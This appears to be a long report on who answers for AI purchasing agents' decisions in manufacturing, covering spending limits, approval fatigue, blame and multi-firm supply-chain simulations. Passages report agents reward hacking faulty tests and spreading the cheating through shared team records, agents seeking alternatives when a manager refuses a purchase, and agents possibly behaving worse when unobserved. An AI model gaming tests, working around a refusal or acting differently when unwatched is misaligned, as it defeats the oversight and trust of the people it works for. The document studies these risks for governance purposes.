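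IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to limits written in an agent's instructions, which the agent may ignore. This is good advice, but it would not have helped the pump maker, whose software enforced a badly defined limit. IMDA's own example of a limit users might set, requiring approval for "purchases above a certain amount", is just as ambiguous.

The pump maker could have found the fault by testing. IMDA advises companies to check before deployment that an agent asks for approval when it should. Here, the company could have given a false demand for 8,000 castings to a copy of the agent that was disconnected from the supplier, and checked whether the purchase stopped for approval. This would have taken an hour or two. A record of successful orders is a poor substitute for such a test, because 500 correct orders based on a sound feed don't show what happens when the feed is wrong.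 The same problem affects Gieger and Metzger's suggestion that people approve an agent's proposals at first and give it more autonomy as its accuracy improves.

### Waiting for an answer, and stopping the agent

An agent that reaches its limit needs someone to ask. If nobody is reachable, IMDA advises denying the action by default. That makes sense for a bank transfer, but in a factory a late order can also do damage. The factory in the first bearings example uses 100 bearings a day and keeps 198 in reserve. If an order waits two days for approval, the factory uses about 200 bearings while it waits, and its risk of running out before the delivery rises from 5% to about 50%.

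The planner can prevent this by adding the approval time to the lead time in the reorder formula, which means holding more stock. Naming a deputy who has to answer within a few hours is cheaper. For parts whose shortage would stop the line, the owner can also let the agent buy a small emergency quantity while it waits, provided the purchase counts towards the ceiling.

The company also needs a way to stop the agent altogether. IMDA recommends procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline but leaves the details to each company. It seems best to let anyone on shift pause the agent but only the decision owner restart it, because an unnecessary hour's pause does little harm, while restarting the agent before anyone has found the fault may repeat it.

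Stopping the agent doesn't cancel orders that suppliers have already accepted. Somebody has to list those orders, phone the suppliers and do the agent's work until it is running again. IMDA warns that staff may no longer know how to do a process by hand once agents have taken it over. To keep staff in practice, the pump maker could have a planner work out a week's orders without the agent every few months and compare them with the agent's.

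Owners should review their limits when something changes, not just once a year. IMDA's examples include a new model version, a change to the agent's tools and a shift in the business. A new data source should also trigger a review, given what happened with the demand feed.

### Four roles from the EU's code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility more formally. The relevant part applies to signatories that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models. It does not bind a manufacturer that only uses such a model, but the manufacturer could copy its approach. The code, as published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, sets out four roles, shown here with possible counterparts at the pump maker.

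| Role | At a model provider | At the pump maker |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ownership | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research, and the managers below them | Purchasing manager |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run that work, such as a chief risk officer | Financial controller |
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body | One member of the board |
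| Assurance | Internal audit or an equivalent, with outside checks where appropriate | The company's outside auditor |

The most useful feature for a manufacturer is the separation of ownership from monitoring. A purchasing manager benefits when the agent buys quickly, and so has some reason to accept a loose limit. The financial controller doesn't benefit from fast buying, and so would be a better person to run the test with 8,000 castings.

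Dividing responsibility among four roles also lets each person assume that another has checked. The pattern helps only if the owner remains the first to answer for the agent's orders and the other three have separate tasks, such as testing the limit or reading the test results. Even the companies that the code covers may find the division hard to apply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on interpreting these provisions, concentrates on the four roles because they most need clarification.

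A mid-sized manufacturer will not have a risk committee. The code allows smaller providers to assign oversight mainly to one board member, and the pump maker could do the same.

### Measuring how much an agent decides alone

A register shows what an agent may do, but an agent may ask for help more or less often than its owner expects. In July 2026 Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, proposed a score for how independently an agent works in practice. They count tasks, the small units of work into which an agent breaks its goal, such as checking stock or placing an order. The score combines two rates:

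$$AS = w_1 \cdot IR + w_2 \cdot (1 - CR)$$

The initiative rate, $IR$, is the share of tasks that the agent set itself, and the consultation rate, $CR$, is the share on which it consulted someone. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. If an agent carries out 40 tasks, sets 30 of them itself and consults someone on 4, its initiative rate is 0.75 and its consultation rate is 0.1. With equal weights, its score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.825.

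Software can calculate this from a log while the agent works. If an agent's score rose from 0.82 to 0.95 in the week after a model update, its owner would have good reason to check what the agent had stopped asking about. Trumpler and colleagues intend the score for this kind of continuous monitoring and stress that it does not measure how good the decisions are.

It has a serious weakness as a guide to risk because it counts every task equally, whatever its value. An agent that asks about four orders for printer paper but buys €160,000 of castings without asking gets the same score as one that does the reverse.

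The score also depends on how finely the agent divides its work. In the example, people set 10 tasks and the agent added 30. If the agent had split its 30 tasks into 90 and still consulted someone on 4, its score would have been 0.93, even though it had decided nothing more. The pump maker's limit has the same flaw, since both count pieces without measuring what they add up to. For purchasing, a better figure would be the share of spending that no person approved, which was 100% in the castings order.

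Trumpler and colleagues tested their score in the beer game, a supply-chain simulation. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order beer from the next firm up the chain, and small changes in customer demand tend to grow into large swings further up. A language-model agent ran each firm for ten weeks. Orders took two weeks to reach the supplier, and goods took at least two more to arrive. Firms paid €1 for each unit in stock and €2 for each unit they owed a customer.

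The researchers varied autonomy by writing five sets of instructions, from one in which the user makes every decision to one in which the user only watches. They changed the instructions for one firm at a time, kept the other three on the middle setting, and ran each combination 12 times, for a total of 240 runs. They then compared each firm's score with its costs.

| Firm | Average cost | Change in cost as the score rises by 0.1 | p-value |
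|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | €20 lower | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | €21 lower | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | €6 higher | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | €7 higher | 0.018 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if autonomy and cost were unrelated. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. By that standard, higher autonomy was associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, but had no significant effect for the factory or the wholesaler. Trumpler and colleagues suggest giving agents more freedom at the factory end of the chain and keeping closer human oversight near the customer.

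The experiment cannot support the advice about oversight, because the simulated human was a line of code that approved every request, so consulting it could never correct a mistake. A real person might have refused the retailer's worst orders or delayed its best ones, and the simulation cannot show which.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. An agent may ask for help more often when a run is already going badly, which would lower its score and make autonomy appear to reduce costs. Comparing costs across the five sets of instructions would avoid this problem, because the researchers chose the instructions in advance.

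The significant results are also fairly weak. Testing four firms gives four chances of a lucky result, and a common correction for this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which neither the distributor nor the retailer meets. A combined analysis found that the effect of autonomy on cost changed along the chain (p = 0.015), but most autonomy scores were near the top of the scale, with an average of 0.83, so the experiment included few runs with little autonomy. The agents also played the game poorly. Retailers filled only 29% of orders on average, although their instructions set a target of 95%. This evidence is too weak for a pump maker to use in setting limits on what its agents may decide alone.

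### An owner or a scapegoat

A company can quickly name decision owners without changing anything else, but the purchasing manager would then take the blame for a data feed that the IT staff maintain, a limit that an integrator configured and a model that its provider can replace without notice. Critics can fairly call such an owner a scapegoat. On Porter and colleagues' account, a person who could not have foreseen the harm or acted otherwise is not to blame, so naming someone in a register does not by itself make them blameworthy.

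The objection is a reason to give owners knowledge and power, and the EU's code includes several of the conditions needed for this. Providers that sign it must give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, computing capacity and access to information. They also commit to promoting a culture in which staff can challenge decisions about risk. One sign of such a culture is that nobody suffers for reporting a danger to the authorities.

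Besides knowing about the single feed and the per-order limit, the purchasing manager at the pump maker would need the power to lower the limit, refuse a new data source and pause the agent without asking a superior, and time in the working week to do so. The manager must also have accepted the role and be able to give it up if the conditions change. Otherwise, the company could add agents to the register until no one could keep track of them all.

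The purchasing manager who owns the agent's decisions cannot examine every order, even when well equipped. The manager should still be able to explain any order afterwards, and should answer for setting a sensible limit and having it tested. But it would be unfair to blame the manager personally for every bad order. For example, the provider might change the model overnight, and the agent might misread an accurate data feed the next morning.

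A company can check whether its decision owners have real power by asking whether any of them has ever paused an agent or lowered its limit against a superior's wishes, and what happened next. If only the managing director can stop the agent, the managing director is its real decision owner, even if someone else is listed in the register.

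## Does approving a decision make a person responsible for it?

The purchasing manager cannot examine every order, but the pump maker could require somebody to approve each one before the agent sends it. There is a good case for this, because unsupervised software can repeat an absurd mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* mentions pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of other products at £0.01, a mistake that cost small vendors as much as £100,000. Anyone who had to approve those prices would surely have rejected them.

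Approval also gives the trace an end point by adding a name, a time and the text of the request to the decision record. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have adopted much the same procedure. The agent pauses before a consequential action, shows a person structured information, and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets the person confirm the action or take back control and change its details. A manager who doubted a purchase of 8,000 castings could cut it to 4,000 instead of refusing it and leaving the factory with none.

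The person recorded as approving an order may not deserve blame for it. Their approval helped cause the order, since the agent could not have sent it otherwise. But under Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame, whether they are also at fault depends on what they could see and do.

### Ten hours of reading

The planner in the castings order did not approve anything, because the daily summary listed what the agent had already done. If the pump maker had asked the planner to approve all 300 lines in advance, the job would have taken ten hours at two minutes per line, which is about enough time to compare a quantity with demand and stock. If the planner could spare one hour a day, the planner would have 12 seconds for each line.

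The planner could instead spend the hour properly checking 30 randomly chosen lines. If each of the four castings orders takes up one line, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 35%. Even after picking one, the planner would see an order for 2,000 castings, half of what the company needs, and would have no reason to object. A diligent planner would probably have missed the mistake too.

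People who receive too many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from programmers and other computer users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted without approval for each action, in some cases because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt left out information users needed, for example by showing a command but not its effect on their files. A purchasing request has the same defect if it shows an order number and a price but not how long the stock will last.

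Habitual approvals can also widen an agent's authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than because they trust the agent more. Some permission systems use past decisions to predict or adjust future permissions. If a tired planner approved every castings order for a month, such a system might stop requiring approval for them.

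Automation bias is a different problem, the tendency to trust automated output too much and stop forming an independent view. Extra time helps a tired reviewer but may not help one who already assumes the software is right. Good software makes the bias worse. The organisers of the workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) told participants that companies use AI systems only if they are very good at their task, so the remaining errors are very difficult to detect. If one line in 1,000 is wrong, a planner who reads 300 lines a day will see about three errors among 3,000 lines in two working weeks. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* says that factory employees who have approved hundreds of accurate recommendations may stop examining them closely, and their role becomes "ceremonial".

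### Blame for the nearest person

When a bad order is approved, the approver is the easiest person to identify. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame an operator who had little control over an automated system. Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

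One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the recurring blockage that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor, but early news reports still focused on operator error.

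Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the automatic system handed control to the pilots, one of whom raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. American news outlets emphasised the pilots' failure, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

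Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made mistakes. The problem is that the public focused on them and overlooked the people who designed the controls, put off the repairs or wrote the rules. But when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had already identified the software fault by the time the accidents became widely known.

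Elish chose these famous accidents to illustrate a pattern in mostly American press coverage, so they don't show how often companies blame the wrong employee. But the pump maker's decision record shows how that company could do so. The integrator's mistake appears as four passed limit checks, while the planner's summary is marked "not opened". A director who skims the record will blame the planner. If the planner had clicked "approve" on 300 lines in ten minutes, the record would show four approvals under the planner's name, and the planner would be in even more trouble despite having had no more control.

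### When overruling the software pays

Human approval is worthwhile only if people's judgement improves on the software's. Several companies have let researchers test whether it does, using real products and money.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at an American car parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged poorly performing products for removal from stores, but its buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the experiment, which lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The retailer followed the buyers' decisions in randomly chosen stores and ignored them in the others. The stores that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable.

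For products new to the market, however, the buyers' decisions raised profit by more than 23%. New parts have no sales history for software to learn from. The buyers could ask their suppliers, who also supply the dealerships that handle replacement parts while cars are under warranty. The buyers lost money overall because most of the products were old enough for the software to predict well.

Human judgment did better in a later experiment. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare-parts chain adjust the demand forecast fed into the inventory software, which still calculated the stock levels. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than with automation alone.

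The mathematics in Kesavan and colleagues' appendix explains when such adjustments help. If $\varepsilon$ is the error in the software's forecast and $\eta$ is the change a merchant makes, the variance of the adjusted forecast's error is

$$\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

The middle term is never negative, so a merchant who makes changes at random makes the forecast worse. Changes help only if they tend to offset the software's errors, and by enough to outweigh the noise they add. In this experiment, the changes added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770.

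The merchants spent much of their effort on products where it added little profit. Among established products, they changed the forecast for about 82% of high-margin products and 79% of low-margin ones. Yet the fifth of products that had earned the most in the previous year accounted for 97% of the net gain in profit, and in some of the lower-earning groups the changes slightly reduced profit. With 24 merchants and 17,476 products, reviewing only the top fifth would have saved a great deal of work and given up almost none of the gain.

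The two experiments involved different decisions, so they don't prove that correcting a forecast always works better than overruling the result. But they suggest that people help most when they know something the software doesn't. In the castings order, the useful fact was that the customer had placed one order, not two. A person could have entered that fact and left the agent to calculate that it needed 4,000 castings.

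Warehouse workers also depart from software's instructions for different reasons. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied packers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, who ignored the recommended packing for 5.8% of packages, typically by choosing a larger box. Some packers knew a better solution, while others were unable or unwilling to follow a complicated one. The researchers built an algorithm that predicted when packers would switch to a larger box and adjusted the recommendation in advance. They tested it for two weeks in 2018 on 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the packages for which the algorithm predicted a switch, the rate of switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing took 4.5% less time.

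That experiment shows that a company can learn from repeated overrides. If a purchasing manager keeps cutting an agent's castings orders, someone should check whether the agent is using bad data before telling the manager to trust it. The experiment compared two algorithms, so it doesn't measure the value of the workers' freedom to deviate.

Managers' motives also matter. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers postponed orders that the software recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found, using data from a large retailer, that managers improved forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but sometimes made them worse because of stakeholder pressure or badly designed incentives. For example, a planner who is blamed for stoppages but never for surplus stock has a reason to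 approve excessive orders.

None of these experiments tested a person approving an AI agent's purchase orders at a factory, but they suggest that an approver who often says no isn't necessarily doing a good job. The car-parts buyers often rejected recommendations, and doing so cost their company money. They were also more clearly responsible for the result than someone who lets a recommendation through, because they chose to keep the product themselves.

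### Delegation and dishonesty

Approvers may take less care if a decision doesn't feel like theirs. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites research suggesting that operators of automated systems can feel less responsible for what happens. A larger set of experiments tested whether delegating to a machine also changes what people are willing to have done for them.

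In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people roll a die ten times. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two for a 2 and so on, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others used one of three methods to tell a machine how to report them.

| Who reports, and how | Share who were honest |
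|---|---|
| The participant reports each roll | 95% |
| A machine follows exact rules that the participant writes | About 75% |
| A machine learns from examples that the participant chooses | About 50% |
| A machine pursues a goal that the participant sets on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, had nearly the same result. The researchers think that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for cheating, and in the die-rolling task such requests were not clearly more common with machines than with people. But across the die task and a second task about evading tax, language models complied roughly 60% to 95% of the time when told to cheat fully, while human agents complied 25% to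 40% of the time.

These results apply only partly to factories. The participants risked a few cents and had no colleagues, auditors or career to worry about. They gave instructions but did not approve anything. Köbis and colleagues also asked about moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the experiments show that people cheated more, but not that they felt less responsible. The castings order also differs from the experiments because nobody involved was trying to cheat.

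The findings are more relevant to a manager who sets an agent's goal than to one who approves its orders. A purchasing manager who would never tell a buyer to ignore a doubtful safety certificate might tell an agent to "minimise cost" and not ask how it did so. A company should treat choosing that goal as a separate decision and make someone responsible for it, even if somebody else approves the orders that follow.

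The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher reported in 2012 that a person could shift blame for an unfair choice by letting someone else make it. Other participants, who could punish either of them, tended to punish whoever had made the choice. The delegate in that study was a human being, but nobody can usefully punish an AI purchasing agent, so colleagues might blame the manager who deployed it or the planner who clicked "approve".

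### Oversight as an excuse

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and found two flaws. People often cannot provide the oversight the policies require, and the policies make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial software because the presence of a person makes it look safe. As a result, oversight can become a rubber stamp, create a false sense of security and shift blame from the people who chose the software to the employees who operate it.

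The argument applies easily to a private company. A pump maker's board might worry that its ordering agent relies on a single, untested demand feed. If the board hears that a person approves every order, it may stop asking about the feed. If the company then loses money on a bad order, the directors can cite the approval rule in their defense, and the agent's provider can blame the person who approved it.

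Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public could review both. A manufacturer has no equivalent public review, but its board could ask for the same evidence.

Supporters of human review can reply that most of these objections are to reviewing every decision, and that review works when it is selective and reviewers are informed, have enough time and have the power to refuse. Will Dutton of the automation company UiPath tells Manufacturing Today that companies can manage by exception and set thresholds, with approval for high-value or commercially sensitive activities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists other options, such as reviewing a plan before the agent carries it out, having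 the agent signal uncertainty, and flagging irreversible actions.

Selective review would have suited the pump maker. Suppose the software groups orders by run and flags any purchase well above last year's usual quantity. If it flags ten purchases a day and the planner spends ten minutes on each, the work takes an hour and 40 minutes instead of ten hours. The castings would appear as a single purchase of 8,000, compared with the usual quantity of about 4,000, and the planner would have time to check the demand data and find the same customer order listed twice.

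The reply succeeds in this case only because the filter uses last year's figures rather than the faulty feed. Selective review also means nobody approves the other 290 or so lines, so whoever chose the filter is responsible for what it lets through. Green is right to ask for evidence, and a manufacturer that relies on selective review should check whether its reviewers catch any errors.

### When an approver shares the responsibility

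An approver fairly shares responsibility for a bad order under these conditions:

- The request showed the facts that mattered, or made it obvious where to look for them.
- The approver had enough time and knew enough about the subject to judge it.
- The approver knew that checking for this kind of mistake was part of the job.
- The approver could refuse or change the order without suffering for it, and the refusal would hold.

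How much responsibility the purchasing manager bears depends heavily on how the request is worded. A manager who accepts a request that reads "2,000 castings, €40,000, approved supplier" has no reason to suspect a problem and is not to blame for the surplus. If the request reads "8,000 castings in four orders, €160,000, usual purchase 4,000", a manager who accepts it without asking why bears a real share of the responsibility. So do the people behind the feed and the limit, because the manager's carelessness doesn't excuse theirs.

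An agent may find a way around a manager's refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that software agents are designed to look for alternatives when denied permission. If a manager refuses a purchase of castings, a purchasing agent might try another supplier or request a smaller quantity. The software should therefore block all further castings purchases until the manager lifts the block.

Some approvers know that they cannot properly check what they approve. A planner who tells a superior that 300 lines are too many to check has passed the problem to someone who can solve it. If the superior does nothing, most of the responsibility for missed errors moves to the superior. A planner who clicks through the list every day and says nothing keeps some of the responsibility, mainly for letting others believe that somebody was checking.

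A company can test whether its approvers are really reviewing anything, although each measure can mislead.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | The approver accepts everything, including orders that later prove wrong | If 98% of orders are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 98% |
| Time per item | Two seconds for a request that needs two minutes | A request may stay open while the approver is at lunch |
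| Changes and questions | The approver never amends an order or asks about one | Frequent changes can make results worse, as the car-parts buyers showed |
| Planted errors caught | The approver misses most of them | A handful of tests gives only a rough figure |

Approval rates are the easiest measure of human review to collect and to misread. Green mentions guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. But if 2% of orders are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98 out of 100 and a careless one approves all 100, so their approval rates are nearly the same. Setting a target for refusals would be worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good orders.

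Planted errors are the best test because the company already knows which orders are wrong. Over a few months, it might mix 20 false orders in with the real ones, such as orders with a doubled quantity or for a part the factory no longer uses, and mark them so that the purchasing software doesn't send them. If the approver catches 3 of the 20, the measured catch rate is 15%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. Even 36% is too low for the company to treat approval as a serious safeguard. Before it blames the approver, the company should give the same 20 orders to an experienced colleague with plenty of time. If the colleague also misses most of them, the approval request probably leaves out something an approver needs to know.

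## Who answers when several companies' agents interact and none is at fault?

Spending limits, decision owners and approvals work within one company and catch orders that are wrong for that company. But some losses come from orders that are each reasonable for the company placing them and do harm only in combination. The best-known example is the bullwhip effect, in which a small change in what customers buy causes increasingly large swings in orders further up the supply chain.

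### Three sensible orders

Suppose a dealer sells 100 electric fans a week. It buys them from a wholesaler, which buys them from a factory, which buys one motor per fan from a motor maker. The dealer, wholesaler and factory each have an agent that orders the amount their customers just ordered, plus twice the change from the week before.

The rule makes sense because deliveries take two weeks, so each firm needs two weeks' demand in stock or on the way. If weekly demand rises by 10 units, the firm needs 20 more. The two weeks' demand is the $dL$ part of the reorder formula, updated with the latest demand figure.

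In the second week customers buy 110 fans, and they go on buying 110. If each order passes up the chain within the week, the orders look like this:

| Week | Customers buy | Dealer orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 190 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

The motor maker pays for overtime in the second week and has no orders in the third, although customers only ever wanted 10 more fans. With a lead time of $L$ weeks, each firm multiplies the change it sees by $1+L$, so after $n$ firms a change of $\Delta$ has become

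$$\Delta(1+L)^n$$

which here is 10 × 3³ = 270. The wholesaler's agent cannot tell that 20 of the dealer's 130 fans are a single top-up of stock, so it plans for demand of 130 a week.

Methods for dividing a loss among its causes still work here. If any one of the three firms had passed on exactly the order it received, the motor maker would have received an order for 190 motors instead of 370. Each firm's rule is therefore a but-for cause, and because the three contribute equally, Shapley values assign each a third of the 260 excess motors. But software that searches a log for a faulty step would find nothing, because every agent read the right figure and calculated correctly.

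It is harder to say whether anyone is to blame. Every purchasing manager can be expected to know about the bullwhip effect, so the firms can't claim it was unforeseeable. But a dealer that orders only 110 fans is more likely to run out of stock, while most of the benefit goes to a motor maker it has never dealt with. It isn't obvious that the dealer has a duty to take that risk for the motor maker's sake.

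The four classic causes of the bullwhip effect are forecasting, ordering in batches, rationing of scarce goods and price changes. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue removed all four. Human players still produced the effect, partly because they did not fully count the goods they had already ordered. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found the same habit in language-model agents.

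### Agents in simulated supply chains

*Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could avoid such swings by talking to each other. Three agents, each running one firm, ordered stock for customers who wanted up to 20 units at a time. In some versions the agents worked alone. In others they shared information with their neighbours, received a forecast from a simple statistical tool, or bargained over the order in three rounds of messages. The study used two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

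| Arrangement | Total cost, Flash | Total cost, Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working alone | 221,532 | 172,624 |
| Sharing information | 80,822 | 116,508 |
| Alone, with the forecasting tool | 15,967 | 16,645 |
| Sharing information, with the tool | 25,947 | 13,431 |
| Bargaining, with the tool | 12,790 | 15,393 |

The forecasting tool accounts for most of the savings. Ordering exactly what the tool predicted, without a language model, cost 16,645. Bargaining cut that cost by 23% with Flash and 8% with Pro. Bargaining also produced the steadiest orders when the researchers made that the goal, though steady orders can be expensive. A fixed formula that kept orders steady cost 212,223, compared with 159,094 for a crude restocking rule.

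When the agents bargained, the buyer's agent tended to hold its position and the supplier's to give way. That helped here because the buyer was closer to the real demand, but in a real supply chain it could also lead suppliers to regularly accept terms that suit their customers. Jannelli and colleagues conclude that a person still has to be involved because the agents' output is too unreliable and hard to explain.

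Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with the beer game, the four-firm simulation in which Trumpler and colleagues tested their autonomy score. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* reported in December 2025 that agents built on recent models cut the chain's total costs by up to 67% compared with teams drawn from more than 100 students. Some older models produced costs five times as high as the students'. Two models failed to give their orders in the required format more than a quarter of the time.

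The team's fuller study, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), raised the best saving to 80% but found that the agents were erratic. The researchers ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each model. Games with GPT-5 mini agents cost 3,927 on average, but the worst cost 8,644. Orders varied more between runs at firms further up the chain and in later weeks, an instability the researchers call the "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week. Asking the model up to 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help.

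Two remedies reduced costs. With the small model Qwen-3 4B, a cap on each agent's total spending cut the average cost by 22% and the worst cost by 45%. Training one shared model on the experience of all four firms cut the average from 1,585 to 952. But when the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

That last result seems to show that companies can each improve their own agent and leave everyone worse off. But it is better evidence against training agents in isolation than against letting each firm pursue its own interest, because the most successful shared training also scored each agent on its own firm's costs. The main difference was that the four firms learned together.

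*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents can cause large swings in orders without breaking rules. Four agents each ran a company under limits on cash, truckloads and production, and the software blocked and logged every breach. The variance of orders at the top of the chain was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand, depending on the model and on whether a fire had stopped the supplier's production. Yet the software blocked at most 7 of the 288 decisions each model made, and nearly all of those were orders the company couldn't afford. No agent proposed a side payment. Most of the swing came from agents ordering nothing for a while and then a lot at once.

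The agents had information that the software was recording breaches, so they might behave worse unobserved. The figures are also very rough. In one pair of games with identical customer demand and no technical failures, the supplier's figure was 8 the first time and 134 the second. A textbook ordering rule without AI reached 41 in games without a fire, so the effect doesn't require language models. The simulations establish that a chain of rule-abiding agents can produce very large swings, but they can't predict how large the swings would be in a real industry.

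### Conduct that spreads through a group

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. None of the tasks involved supply chains. In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

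Testing one agent alone would therefore have given a misleading idea of what the group would do. But the results varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. People also contributed to the group's behaviour. Somebody wrote the faulty test, and much of the early cheating depended on a sentence in the instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. An inquiry into a similar case at a company should start with whoever set up the shared record and the checks.

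### When agents bargain for both sides

The best-documented case of automated bargaining between companies involves Walmart and Pactum, which makes negotiation software. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues report in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and that about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Hiring more buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than it gained. Walmart first tried the chatbot in a three-month pilot in Canada in 2021, with 89 suppliers of goods used in stores, such as shopping carts, according to the Program on Negotiation's *Chatbot Negotiations*. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) reports that by late 2022 the chatbot was reaching agreement with 68% of the suppliers it approached.

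Companies differ on whether a person must approve the terms that software negotiates. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart's software settles replenishment terms for some low-margin goods without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk an expert approves the final agreement. Pactum now has more than 50 large corporate customers and says that one of them, Honeywell, has run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations.

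In the Walmart case, the chatbot bargained with human suppliers. A person on the other side is an informal check at no extra cost to either company. If the pump maker's four orders had reached a salesperson at the foundry who knew the account, that person might have phoned to ask why the company suddenly wanted 8,000 castings. An AI sales agent told to fill the foundry's capacity would probably have accepted all four. If it also used the rule from the fan example, it would have treated the rise from 4,000 to 8,000 as a trend and ordered metal for 16,000 castings.

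When both companies use agents, contract law determines whether the deal binds them. Within each company, whoever set the agent's goal and the range of terms it could accept should answer for its decisions. Suppose the foundry's agent offers a 10% discount on a double order, and the pump maker's agent accepts because its goal is the lowest price per casting. Both agents followed their instructions, but the pump maker's goal rewards buying too much, so the person who chose it should answer for the surplus.

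When two companies bargain, somebody is usually answerable in this way, because someone wrote each set of instructions. Responsibility is harder to trace in a longer chain. The motor maker in the fan example has no contract with the dealer or the wholesaler and can't see their ordering rules. Its only complaint against the factory is that the factory ordered a lot of motors one week and none the next.

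### Making somebody answer for the network

When no party bears responsibility, Hu and colleagues would assign it to institutions, but most supply chains have no institution to take it on. The proposals below would create one or reduce the need for one, and are listed roughly from the easiest to agree on to the hardest.

| Proposal | Who would have to agree | Why firms may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pauses when orders swing | One firm can start alone, if its suppliers tolerate late orders | In a shortage, a firm that waits loses stock to its rivals |
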